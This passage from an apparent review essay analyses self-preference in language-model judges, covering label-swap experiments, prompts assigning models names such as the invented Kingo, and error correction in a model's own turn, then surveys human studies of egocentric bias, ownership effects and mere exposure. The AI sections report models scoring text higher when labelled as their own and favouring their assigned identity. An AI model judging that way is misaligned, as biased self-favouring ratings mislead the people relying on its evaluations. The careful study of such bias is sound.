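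These averages don't rule out an influence of true authorship. Any preference a judge had for its own sets was already in its blind scores, and the matching removed it by pairing those sets with slightly better ones by other models. That left little room for true authorship to make a difference, and the KAIST team treats this result as a check on the matching. The finding that false labels worked as well as true ones is more informative, because a judge that could tell which sets it had made might have discounted a false label. The sets did contain clues to their authorship, since a simple statistical classifier named the right model for 50.7% of them, when guessing would give 10%, but the judges showed no sign of using those clues.

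The researchers also compared each judge's labelled scores with its blind scores. These are some of the changes, in points on the 7-point scale:

| Judge | Labelled its own | Labelled another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
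| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for text labeled as their own and lowered them for text labeled as another model's. Claude and DeepSeek only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. Averaged over all ten judges, the self-label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the other-model label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two thirds of the effect came from the lowered scores.

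I trust the difference between the labels more than this split, though, because the blind prompt differed slightly from the labelled ones. The labelled prompt for a judge's own set also mentioned that the ingredients had been picked as the most useful for a single story, which might change scores by itself. Llama's scores fell under both labels.

The experiment also has no third label, such as "a human writer's selection". According to the KAIST team, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) found that judges rank work credited to an expert or another human above work credited to a language model. Judges in the experiment may therefore be responding partly to the words "language model", which appear only in the other label.

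The team repeated the experiment with ordinary prose. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and a model outside the group, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. As a share of the scale, the effect on the overall score is less than a third of the effect on story ingredients.

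A general preference for its own work should have led a judge to raise the feasibility score too. Perhaps the label made the proposals seem bolder, and the judges rated bolder ideas as less feasible. The feasibility result could also be a fluke, since the researchers tested five scales and the evidence is not very strong (p = 0.016). If the result replicates, the label changes how a judge interprets a proposal and doesn't just add points to it.

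### Telling a model who it is

A prompt can also keep the text the same and tell the judge that it has a different name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, did this in 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. Most of the experiments used a word-association task. The model receives eight good words, such as "love" and "smart", and eight bad ones, such as "war" and "dumb", in mixed order. After each word it writes one of two names, for example GPT or Gemini.

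score = (good words given to its own name + bad words given to the rival) / 16

A score of 50% means no preference. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o scored 98% against Gemini, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97% against GPT. But through its API, the connection that programmers use, GPT-4o scored only 52.7% against Gemini.

The ChatGPT website's hidden instructions apparently begin "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". The API doesn't add this line, and GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself without it. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. The researchers then added the line, sometimes with the right name and sometimes with a wrong one, such as Kingo, a model they had invented.

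| Model | Preference measured | Prompt gives its real name | Prompt gives the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama over Qwen | 64.3% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | DeepSeek over Mistral | 95.8% | 60.6% |

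Reputation could explain Saraf and colleagues' results, but not the preference for Kingo, an invented model that has no reputation. That preference must come from the line in the prompt. Mentioning a name isn't enough to produce it. When the prompt stated that GPT-4o was not ChatGPT, its score for GPT over Gemini was between 42% and 50%, depending on the wording.

A model's existing associations still affect its preferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave its own name a score of 77% to 87% even when the prompt denied that it was Gemini, which may be why the name's score fell only to 55.6% when the prompt called the model ChatGPT. The researchers also tested the names of the companies' chief executives. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman even when the prompt called it ChatGPT, giving Altman a score of 38%. Altman's score fell to 9% when the prompt called the model Gemini.

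### What a score of 94% measures

These percentages mostly measure how consistently a model chooses the same name across runs, rather than how strongly it prefers that name. GPT-4o's figure without an assigned identity was close to even, at 52.7%, but it divided the words evenly in only one of 240 runs. It leaned towards GPT in 125 runs and towards Gemini in 114. The reported effect size implies that the scores varied almost as widely as they possibly could, so in most runs one name must have received nearly all the good words and the other nearly all the bad.

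The model seems to have put the good words under one name and the rest under the other, choosing more or less at random which name got the good ones. When told "You are ChatGPT", it made the same choice nearly every time. Even a slight preference could produce this consistency, because one choice determines most of the sixteen answers.

The effect sizes are hard to interpret for a related reason. Lehr and colleagues report Cohen's d, which for this task is

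d = (average score − 50%) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation used to calculate d reflects differences between individuals in a study of people, but here it reflects how much one model's answers vary across nearly identical prompts, which may be very little. Claude's 97.0% preference for itself over GPT has a d of 5.2, while GPT-4o's larger preference for itself over Gemini, 98.4%, has a d of only 4.3. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as Gemini, d reached −37.5. Lehr and colleagues note that effects as large as some of these are rare in human data, but a d this large shows that the model answers consistently, not that its preference is stronger than any person's.

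GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also old models, and the researchers chose them partly because the models couldn't identify themselves. Four models that reason before answering, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, correctly named their own model family in 314 of 320 answers without help from the prompt. A false name might influence models like these less, though the main experiments didn't test that.

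### Preference or role-play

"You are Kingo" can be read as an instruction to speak for Kingo, and anyone playing a product's spokesman would praise the product. On this view, the model is complying with a request and has no preference of its own. Using an invented name doesn't answer this objection, because an actor can praise a product that doesn't exist.

Lehr and colleagues reply with two more experiments. In the first, they added an instruction to the prompt to be "neutral and unbiased", reasoning that a model playing a role would now play a neutral one. GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Gemini fell from 94.3% to 83.5%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for itself over GPT didn't change.

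This is evidence against a simple form of role-play, but the task gives a neutral model few ways to show its neutrality. The model must put a name after every word and may not answer at random. It can refuse the whole task, and GPT-4o did so 65 times under this instruction and 91 times under a milder one, although it had hardly ever refused before. The researchers report these refusals but leave them out of the scores, so the 83.5% covers only the runs in which the model did not refuse.

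For their other reply, they replaced the names with pronouns. GPT-4o had to label each word with either a self term ("I", "me" or "myself") or an other term ("they", "other" or "not me"). With no system prompt, and so no assigned role, it matched self terms with good words and other terms with bad words 99.9% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 78% of the time.

Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models link "me" with "good" before they have a name, and that the link then passes to whatever name the prompt supplies. That would explain the Kingo result. But a model might also pair "me" with good words because people do so in the text it learned from. The task would then measure an association with a word rather than the model's attitude towards itself. The researchers suggest that the pattern may come from linguistic associations learned early in training. A chat model also has a role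 even without a system prompt, because its developers have trained it to answer as a helpful assistant, and a helpful assistant is presumably good.

A sharper test would compare "You are Kingo" with an explicit instruction to play a role, such as "Answer as a Kingo salesman would", on questions that have right answers. For example, the model could estimate from a table of results how often Kingo was correct. If the model exaggerated as the salesman but not when told it was Kingo, it would be doing something other than acting when told it was Kingo. If it exaggerated equally under both instructions, there would be little reason to distinguish between them.

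The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants fair verdicts. A commercial chatbot gets its name from the same kind of line, and its ratings are no more reliable if the bias comes from playing a part. The distinction matters more for the comparison with people, who come to favour things an experimenter has randomly assigned to them, even though nobody has asked them to play a part.

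### From words to ratings

An association between a name and good words need not affect decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but didn't systematically favour men when choosing candidates for them. So they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot on 7-point scales. The candidate praised one model and dismissed another, and the product and the chatbot each ran on one model instead of its competitor.

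The ratings followed the assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons, but they moved much less than the words had. When the prompt called GPT-4o ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When the prompt called it Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The largest gap was in the safety ratings of the medical chatbot. When the prompt called it Gemini, GPT-4o gave 5.12 to the version that ran on Gemini and 4.57 to the version that ran on GPT.

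Low variance inflates the effect sizes here as well. For the security product, a difference of 0.12 points has a d of 0.74, which is fairly large by the usual standards. Lehr and colleagues also report a win rate. If we draw one rating at random from each version, the version that matches the assigned identity wins 65.6% of the time. Asking for neutrality hardly changed this rate. But the two versions were otherwise identical, so even a tiny bonus could decide the winner. If two candidates differed by half a point on merit, a bonus of 0.1 would rarely change the choice.

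These tasks don't test how a model judges its own writing, which it may not favor even if it favors its own name. On its public website, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own name a score of 92.7% against GPT in the word task. In Saraf and colleagues' experiment, the same model's support for its own blog posts fell sharply when they were labeled Gemini. The tests differ in many ways, but a model that pairs its name with "wonderful" evidently doesn't always favor a text labeled with that name.

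### Answers in the model's own turn

Chat software marks each passage as coming from the user or the model, so a passage can be labeled as the model's own without any wording that says so. Researchers can put the same passage in either place. According to the KAIST team, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that self-preference grows when models revise their own output, where the draft is usually treated as the model's own.

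Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested how the position of an error affects its correction. A user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. In one version the model's reply already begins with the answer 3, and the model has to continue from there. In the other, the user's message contains the wrong answer. Tsui compared how often models still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's turn / success with the error in the user's turn)

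If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's turn and only 28% of those in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%, compared with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Other results suggest that much of this apparent reluctance to admit a mistake is habit. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. The word changed what was likely to come next, but the error was still in the model's own turn. Answers in ordinary training examples seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. In the five collections of such examples that Tsui examined, the median number of words like "Wait" or "However" was zero, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections of text by reasoning models. Training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

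Whether a turn is marked as the model's or the user's does seem to have some effect of its own. In two smaller models, Tsui found a direction in the activations that distinguishes an error in the model's turn from the same error in the user's. Steering the model along this direction made it correct more of the errors in its own turn, and the mechanism was nearly independent of the one behind "Wait". Tsui limits the claim to conversational role because an error in the model's turn also comes at a different point in the conversation.

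The 64.5% also comes from errors that Tsui inserted, which the models often would not have made and could easily correct. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's turn. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. So for most real errors, a model's failure to correct itself seems to depend more on what it knows than on whose turn the error is in.

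Whether a model keeps its answer also depends on whether it can see that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and let it answer again. In half the conditions, the second prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden.

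Kumaran and colleagues liken this to choice-supportive bias, the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. Part of the difference may have simpler causes. The model's answers contain some randomness, so a model that can't see its first answer may change it by accident. Seeing an answer also makes the model more likely to give it again, much as a phrase repeated in a text becomes more likely to recur.

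The response to criticism fits even less well with a simple attachment to one's own answers. Suppose the model gives its first answer a 75% chance of being right, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the first answer is right should fall to

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.56

When a model receives opposing advice, it should become less confident but keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that models depart from this rule by giving opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice. A judge that only overrated its own work would instead give opposing advice too little weight.

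## Human biases toward what people know to be theirs

Psychologists have used the term "egocentric bias" for more than one finding. Ross, Greene and House, in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, applied it to people's tendency to think their own responses are common. For example, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing an advertising board expected more of their peers to do the same than unwilling students did. In 1979, Michael Ross (not the Lee Ross of the earlier paper) and Fiore Sicoly applied the term to the credit people claim for shared work. Koo and colleagues took the term from the 1979 study, but neither that study nor the false consensus paper measured whether people overrate their own answers.

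In the narrower sense, an egocentric bias is a tendency to give too much weight to one's own view, memory or contribution. It isn't always flattering, because people can also take too much of the blame. Self-enhancement means judging oneself and what belongs to oneself too favourably. An ownership effect is a tendency to value a thing more because one owns it, chose it or made it. All these biases depend on people believing that something is theirs, but exactly what they have to believe varies.

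### Credit and blame for joint work

Ross and Sicoly asked 37 married couples about 20 household matters, including making breakfast, washing dishes and causing arguments. Husband and wife separately marked a line to show how much of each was his doing and how much was hers. If both are accurate, their shares add up to 100%, so

overclaim = husband's claimed share + wife's claimed share − 100%

If a wife claims 70% of the cooking and her husband claims 45%, their claims total 115%, an overclaim of 15 points. At least one of them must be wrong, though we can't tell which from the sum. In 27 of the 37 couples, the claims added up to more than 100%.

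The couples also overclaimed responsibility for unwelcome things, such as causing arguments. Vanity is a poor explanation for this, because someone who wanted to look good would claim too little of the blame. Ross and Sicoly favoured an explanation based on memory. Husbands and wives gave more examples of their own contributions than of their spouse's, and the more their examples leaned towards themselves, the larger the share of responsibility they tended to claim (a correlation of about 0.5).

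In another experiment, the researchers varied whose contributions people recalled. They asked graduate students to list either their own contributions to their undergraduate thesis or their supervisor's. Students who listed the supervisor's contributions gave the supervisor about a third of the credit, while those who listed their own gave the supervisor about a sixth. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016) later found that people overclaim more in larger groups, as we would expect if they overlook their colleagues' work, since a larger group has more colleagues to overlook.

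A person can overclaim in this way without thinking her contributions were any good, but she has to know which ones were hers. If she has forgotten that she washed the dishes on Tuesday, she can't count it toward her share.

### Rating oneself above average

Svenson (1981) asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the others in their group. Of the Americans, 93% placed themselves in the more skilful half, as did 69% of the Swedes. No more than half of a group can be in its better half, so many of the students were wrong. This would not follow if they had compared themselves with the mean, because a few terrible drivers can leave most people better than the mean. For example, if nine drivers have had no accidents and a tenth has had ten, nine of the ten are better than the average of one.

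The obvious explanation is that people want to think well of themselves. Another is that they think about their own skill and neglect everyone else's. Kruger (1999) found evidence for neglect by asking about hard skills as well as easy ones. People tended to rate themselves above average at using a computer mouse but below average at juggling. A simple formula produces both results:

claimed advantage = own skill − w × others' skill

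Skill here is measured from a neutral point, and w, the weight given to other people's skill, should be 1. If w is only 0.5, a driver with a skill of 3 among equally skilled drivers will claim an advantage of 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A juggler with a skill of −3 among equally clumsy jugglers will claim −1.5, a disadvantage that doesn't exist. Giving other people's skill somewhat less weight may even be reasonable, since a person knows much more about her own driving than about anyone else's.

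Neglect can't easily explain every such bias. Two years before their study of couples, Sicoly and Ross (1977), in *Facilitation of ego-biased attributions by means of self-serving observer feedback*, told 70 women that they had succeeded or failed at a test of social sensitivity, then asked how personally responsible they were for the result. The women's answers were biased in ways that flattered them or protected them from blame, and the researchers concluded that this was hard to explain without motives. The bias they later found in couples seems to come from memory instead.

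Later evidence also suggests that both play a part. Zell and colleagues (2020) combined 124 articles with more than 950,000 participants and found a large better-than-average effect, about 0.78 standard deviations. It was stronger for personality traits than for abilities. A trait such as honesty is flattering and harder to check than an ability such as juggling, so people who want to think well of themselves have more freedom in how they rate it.

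People may not notice the bias even when someone describes it to them. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people considered themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves above average insisted that their ratings were accurate even after reading how the bias might have affected them.

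This kind of self-enhancement requires a person to know that she is rating herself. It can extend to her work, but only if she knows the work is hers.

### Owning, choosing and making

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave 22 of 44 students university mugs that cost $6 in the campus shop. The owners named the lowest price they would accept, and the others named the highest price they would pay. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about 11 should have been sold to students who valued them more, but the four rounds produced only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner asked for $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The same students had traded tokens with fixed cash values almost exactly as theory predicts, so they seem to have understood the market.

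The researchers explained the gap by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. A further experiment added "choosers", who had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Choosers and owners faced the same outcomes, a mug or the money, but the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median owner at $7.12. The median buyer valued it at $2.87.

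Owners, however, differ from choosers both in having a mug and in having to give it up. Morewedge, Shu and colleagues (2009) separated the two by giving some buyers a mug and asking what they would pay for a second, identical one. These buyers weren't giving up a mug, but they offered about as much as sellers asked. This suggests that ownership can raise the price people put on a mug even when they don't have to part with one. The size of the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices also depends on the procedure. Plott and Zeiler (2005) gave participants training, practice rounds and anonymity, and found no significant difference between buyers and sellers of mugs.

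Beggan (1992) measured the effect of ownership with ratings instead of prices. He gave people a small gift, a sleeve for keeping drinks cold, and asked them to rate it along with several other objects. Owners rated the sleeve as more attractive than non-owners did, even though they had not chosen it, worked for it or faced losing it. In a further experiment, the effect was stronger among people who had just failed at a task, which Beggan took as a sign that people value their possessions partly to feel better about themselves.

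People can also value a thing more because they made it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named this the "IKEA effect", after the Swedish company whose customers assemble their own furniture. Participants who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of 78 cents for it, while others bid 48 cents for the same kind of box already assembled. In another experiment, people who had folded paper cranes and frogs offered about 23 cents for their own, while other people offered about 5 cents for the same ones. The makers' bids were close to the 27 cents offered for paper animals folded by experts.

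People bid more for their own work only when it ended in a finished product. Participants whom Norton and colleagues stopped two steps before the end bid $0.59 for their unfinished boxes, while those who finished bid $1.46. People who built a set of Lego bricks and then took it apart didn't value it more either. Makers may well value their work more because they enjoy having done the job successfully, which requires them to believe both that they made the thing and that it turned out well enough.

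People can also come to like a thing because they chose it, or because they wrongly believe they did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. In some trials, the experimenters secretly gave them the face they had rejected, and many accepted it as their choice. These people later became more likely to prefer that face. Since they hadn't chosen it, their new preference must have come from believing they had, or from something they did while they believed it, such as explaining the face's attractions.

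### Groups and shapes assigned by chance

In 1971, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues tested whether people would favour their own group even when it was only a label. They had schoolboys in Bristol estimate numbers of dots or choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They told each boy that his answers determined his group, although they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided money between two other boys, identified only by number and group, and could not give any to himself.

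Most of the boys gave more to members of their own group. Some even accepted a smaller sum for their own group if this put it further ahead of the other. A boy had to believe he belonged to the group, but he didn't need any history with it or any reason to think its members were better.

A boy may also have needed to expect something in return before he would favour his own group. Each boy's earnings depended on how others divided their money, so he had reason to favour people who might favour him. When Karp and colleagues (1993) paid the person dividing the money a fixed amount, so that no one could return the favour, the preference for the group disappeared. The boys may therefore have favoured their group as much because they expected favours in return as because of any fondness for what was theirs.

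Sui, He and Humphreys (2012), in *Perceptual effects of social salience*, had people associate geometric shapes with themselves and others. In a typical version, which takes about a minute, the experimenter tells a participant that she is a triangle, her best friend Mary is a circle and a stranger is a square. The participant then sees a shape with a label and presses a key to say whether they match. People respond faster and more accurately to the pair that represents them.

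In control experiments, Sui and colleagues found that the length, concreteness and familiarity of the words didn't explain the result, though "you" is shorter and more common than many other words and so might be easier to match. The advantage also grew when they made the images harder to see. They found a similar effect when people associated the shapes with different amounts of reward, and suggested that a shape associated with oneself may automatically engage the brain's reward system.

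But this experiment measures how quickly and accurately people respond, not how much they like the triangle. It shows that a new association with the self can, within minutes, affect how people process a thing, but not that people would pay more for the triangle or think it better drawn than the square.

Researchers also disagree about how automatic the effect is. Caughey and colleagues found that people classified their own shape faster when the task was to say whom it stood for, but not when they could ignore that association. In their view, the advantage arises when the task draws attention to the association in memory. *Self-association enhances early attentional selection through automatic prioritization of socially salient signals* reports an earlier and more automatic effect, as its title indicates. On either view, participants must first learn which shape stands for them, because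 nothing in the shape itself shows this.

### One's own opinion against advice

People also give extra weight to their own opinions, which psychologists call egocentric discounting of advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discounted both good and poor advice in favour of their own estimates, although they could tell the two kinds of advice apart.

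Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, replicated the effect with 30 students and 15 questions about the dates of historical events. Each student first gave an estimate, then saw it again beside an estimate by another student and gave a final answer. Yaniv measured how far the student moved:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and 0.5 means she moved halfway toward it. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had an average below 0.5.

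In Yaniv's sample question, a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and an adviser says 1830. A student who gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would move to about 1885. Averaging the two dates would give 1867 or 1868, close to the correct answer of 1869. Averaging isn't always this accurate, but it tends to help because two people's errors partly cancel out. Yaniv paid the students a bonus for accurate final answers, so they had a reason to average.

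Someone who knows more than her adviser should give her own view more weight. Yaniv drew the advice at random from other students' estimates, so on average it was probably about as good as the participants' own. But some participants knew more than others, and the more knowledgeable ones discounted the advice more.

Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, designed a task that shows how much weight advice should get. Participants estimate a value from several imperfect measurements. If a participant and an adviser each have the same number of equally reliable measurements, neither can claim special knowledge, and the best weight for the advice is exactly 0.5. Participants in both Germany and China still gave the advice too little weight. The Chinese participants gave it more weight than the German participants did, mainly because they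 were more likely to average the two estimates.

The effect is common, but its size varies with how good the adviser seems. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2023) covers 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

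Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, and give more weight to the view for which they can recall more evidence. Ross and Sicoly's couples similarly gave more credit to the work they remembered. Consistent with this explanation, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that participants weighed other people's estimates largely without bias when they could not first form their own.

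We can't tell from that result whether people favour their own opinion because they know the reasons for it or because they know it is theirs, since they normally know both. Researchers can separate the two explanations by deceiving people about which opinion was their own.

### Estimates under the wrong name

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. Participants then saw each of their answers next to someone else's and could change their minds. For one or two countries, the answer labeled as their own was not the one they had given, and the one attributed to someone else was their real answer.

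Suppose a woman had estimated 80 years for Japan and 68 for Russia. In the second of the four experiments, the researchers might tell her that she had answered 68 for Japan and that another participant had said 80. She should follow the other participant's answer if she remembers why she chose 80, but stay near 68 if she favours whatever she takes to be her own answer.

People stayed closer to the number with their name on it. The table gives the average weights for those who said afterwards that they had not noticed the deception.

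| Experiment | Weight given to real advice | Weight given to own answer presented as advice |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary number presented as the participant's own | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Answers for two countries exchanged | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Answers exchanged and each lowered by 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Answers exchanged, with instructions to answer quickly | 0.16 | 0.22 |

With a weight of 0.26, the woman would answer about 71 for Japan, although she had said 80 a few minutes earlier. In all four experiments, people gave their real answer less than half the weight when they thought it was someone else's, so the reasons behind that answer can't explain the whole bias.

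But participants still gave their real answer more weight than real advice, clearly so in the first three experiments. They may have remembered some of those reasons. Trouche and colleagues also suggest that people more readily believe a claim they have encountered before. In the first experiment, participants had already encountered the real answer but not the arbitrary one, and they gave their real answer more weight there than in any other experiment.

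The bias also doesn't seem to come from people inventing reasons for the false answer once they saw it. That should take time, but participants who had to answer quickly were no less biased, and those who took longer were no more biased. Nor does it seem to be fully explained by people thinking they know better than their advisers. Trouche and colleagues cite a study by Soll and Mannes in which people did overrate themselves, but still discounted the advice after the researchers accounted for this.

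Trouche and colleagues propose instead that people are wary by default of what others tell them, because others may have different interests. A simpler possible explanation is that participants kept the number described as their own because that was easiest. The instructions said they could change their answer if they wished, so they could keep it by doing nothing. The researchers point out that the estimates were off by only 8.1 years on average, which suggests that participants took the task seriously, but they could have thought carefully about their first answer and then seen no need to change it.

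An earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries, described by Trouche and colleagues, found a larger role for real authorship. Participants had to combine four forecasts, one of which was either their own earlier forecast or someone else's. The researchers labelled that forecast, correctly or incorrectly, as the participant's own or another person's. Participants gave it extra weight if it was really theirs, if it was labelled as theirs, or both. A person's own forecast will usually agree with what she still thinks, so she may favour it under another name without recognizing it as hers. Unlike Trouche and colleagues, Harvey and Harries did not tell participants that they had given a different answer.

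### One's own argument under another's name

People in these experiments judged only numbers. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had used the same deception with written arguments, which are closer to the texts that language models judge. They gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their answers. The participants then saw the problems again, with answers and explanations presented as other people's. On one problem, the explanation was actually their own, but the researchers told them that they had given a different answer.

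Among the 108 people in the analysis who said they hadn't noticed, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer the researchers had attributed to them. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers. In a second experiment with 174 people, 58% rejected their own argument, with rejection rates of 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones. Trouche and colleagues conclude that people check an argument more critically, and more accurately, when they believe it is someone else's.

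The second experiment also helps to show how people treat an argument they know to be theirs. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. Of the 86 people in the analysis who later failed to notice that their own argument was being presented as someone else's, 67 (78%) kept their quick answer after arguing for it. They were no more likely to keep a correct answer than an incorrect one. Only 42% accepted the same argument when it came back under another name.

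However, the researchers changed two things at once: they told participants that the argument was someone else's and that their own answer had been different. People are usually harder on arguments for conclusions they reject, whoever wrote them, so the participants may have been reacting to the disagreement rather than to the argument's supposed author. As in the study of estimates, they could also simply have kept the answer on the screen.

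In the first experiment, the share of correct answers among those who missed the deception rose from 41% to 62%, but people keeping the answer attributed to them would explain most of this apparent benefit. The researchers had attributed the right answer to everyone who had been wrong, and a wrong answer to everyone who had been right. If all 108 people had ignored the arguments and kept the attributed answers, 64 (59%) would have been correct. People also rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, which is better evidence of careful judgment. But even this could partly reflect how plausible the attributed answers looked, since those who saw a bad argument also saw the right answer under their own name.

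The results also leave out many participants. About half said they had noticed the deception (53% in the first experiment and 46% in the second), and in both experiments those who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to say so. Trouche and colleagues note that many of those who said they had noticed could not identify the altered problem, so the true number was probably lower. An article in the magazine Discover, also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggests that the people who missed the deception may simply have paid little attention to the problems or to their own answers.

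Researchers could isolate the effect of authorship by showing people an argument they had written and forgotten, telling them that someone else wrote it, and making no claim about their own earlier answer. If these people accepted the argument less often than people who knew the argument was their own, disagreement could not explain the difference.

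## Human liking for the familiar and for one's own unrecognised work

Most of the human biases in the previous section depend on people believing that something is theirs. A language model in a blind evaluation is not told which text is its own, so the nearest human comparison is a person who judges her own work without knowing that it is hers. Psychologists have run such experiments since about 1930, mostly with voices, handwriting and photographs rather than written arguments.

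### Disguised voices and reversed handwriting

In experiments described in *The Expression of Personality*, Werner Wolff collected recordings of people's voices, pictures of their hands and profiles, and samples of their handwriting, reversed to disguise it. He then asked each person to describe the characters of the people behind a set of samples, without mentioning that one was their own. Most people failed to recognise themselves, yet they tended to judge their own samples more strongly than other people's, and usually more favourably. Huntley (1940) also found favourable judgments in similar experiments.

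Wippler-De Bruin (1972), in *Unrecognized self-judgments, experiments related to the "wolff-phenomenon"*, reviewed this work and found the effect again with distorted handwriting. She had hoped to use the effect to diagnose personality, but her prediction that it would vary with extraversion failed.

Wolff gave a psychoanalytic explanation, that people repress their recognition and project a wished-for image of themselves onto the sample. Wippler-De Bruin objected that repression is by definition a response to something painful. Huntley attributed the result to a striving for self-esteem that can operate below awareness. He thought it was strongest when people half recognised their work, and weaker when they recognised it fully and toned down their praise to avoid seeming boastful.

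According to the third explanation, judging one stranger's sample after another makes a person slightly insecure. Her own sample feels familiar, though she can't say why, and this reassures her, so she judges it kindly. This explanation doesn't require her to want to think well of herself.

Huntley's explanation and the familiarity explanation both allow that a person may respond to her own work as something she knows while reporting that she doesn't recognise it. Wippler-De Bruin pointed out that work can hardly be called unrecognised if people recognise it subliminally.

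Gur and Sackeim, in *Self-deception*, compared what people said about whose voice they were hearing with their skin responses, which the researchers treated as a second measure of recognition. The two measures often didn't match when people heard themselves. Gur and Sackeim took this as a sign of self-deception, meaning that a person holds two contradictory beliefs at once and has a motive for being unaware of one of them. Critics replied that the data don't require self-deception. A change in skin response could also mean only that a voice is familiar or startling. Either way, a person's statement that she doesn't recognise a voice is weak evidence that she hasn't registered it at some level.

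In the best-known modern study, *I like my voice better* (Hughes and Harrison, 2013), 80 men and women rated the attractiveness of recorded voices without being told that their own were included. Participants rated their own voices as more attractive than other people did, and as more attractive than the other voices in the set. The first comparison is more informative because it keeps the voice the same and changes only the listener.

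The study's weakness is again that some participants may have recognised themselves. According to Newswise's *Hate the Sound of Your Voice?*, the researchers believed that most hadn't, but a minority who did could produce the whole effect. If 20 of the 80 participants recognised their voices and each gave them 2 extra points, the average for all 80 would rise by half a point, even if the other 60 showed no bias.

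*One's own and similar voices are more attractive than other voices* (2019) extended the finding to variants of a person's own voice. Familiarity explains a liking for voices that merely resemble one's own more easily than pride does, although pride might also extend to anything that sounds like oneself.

### Mere exposure

The familiarity explanation depends on people liking things just because they have encountered them before, as Zajonc (1968) proposed in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*. He showed students invented words that looked Turkish, some once and others up to 25 times, and asked them to guess how positive each word's meaning was. The more often students had seen a word, the more positive they guessed its meaning was. He found similar results with faces and made-up written characters.

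Zajonc also noted that words for good things are more common in ordinary language than words for bad things. This is weaker evidence, because people may talk more about what they like.

In many experiments, liking grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures:

liking = a + b × log₂(number of exposures)

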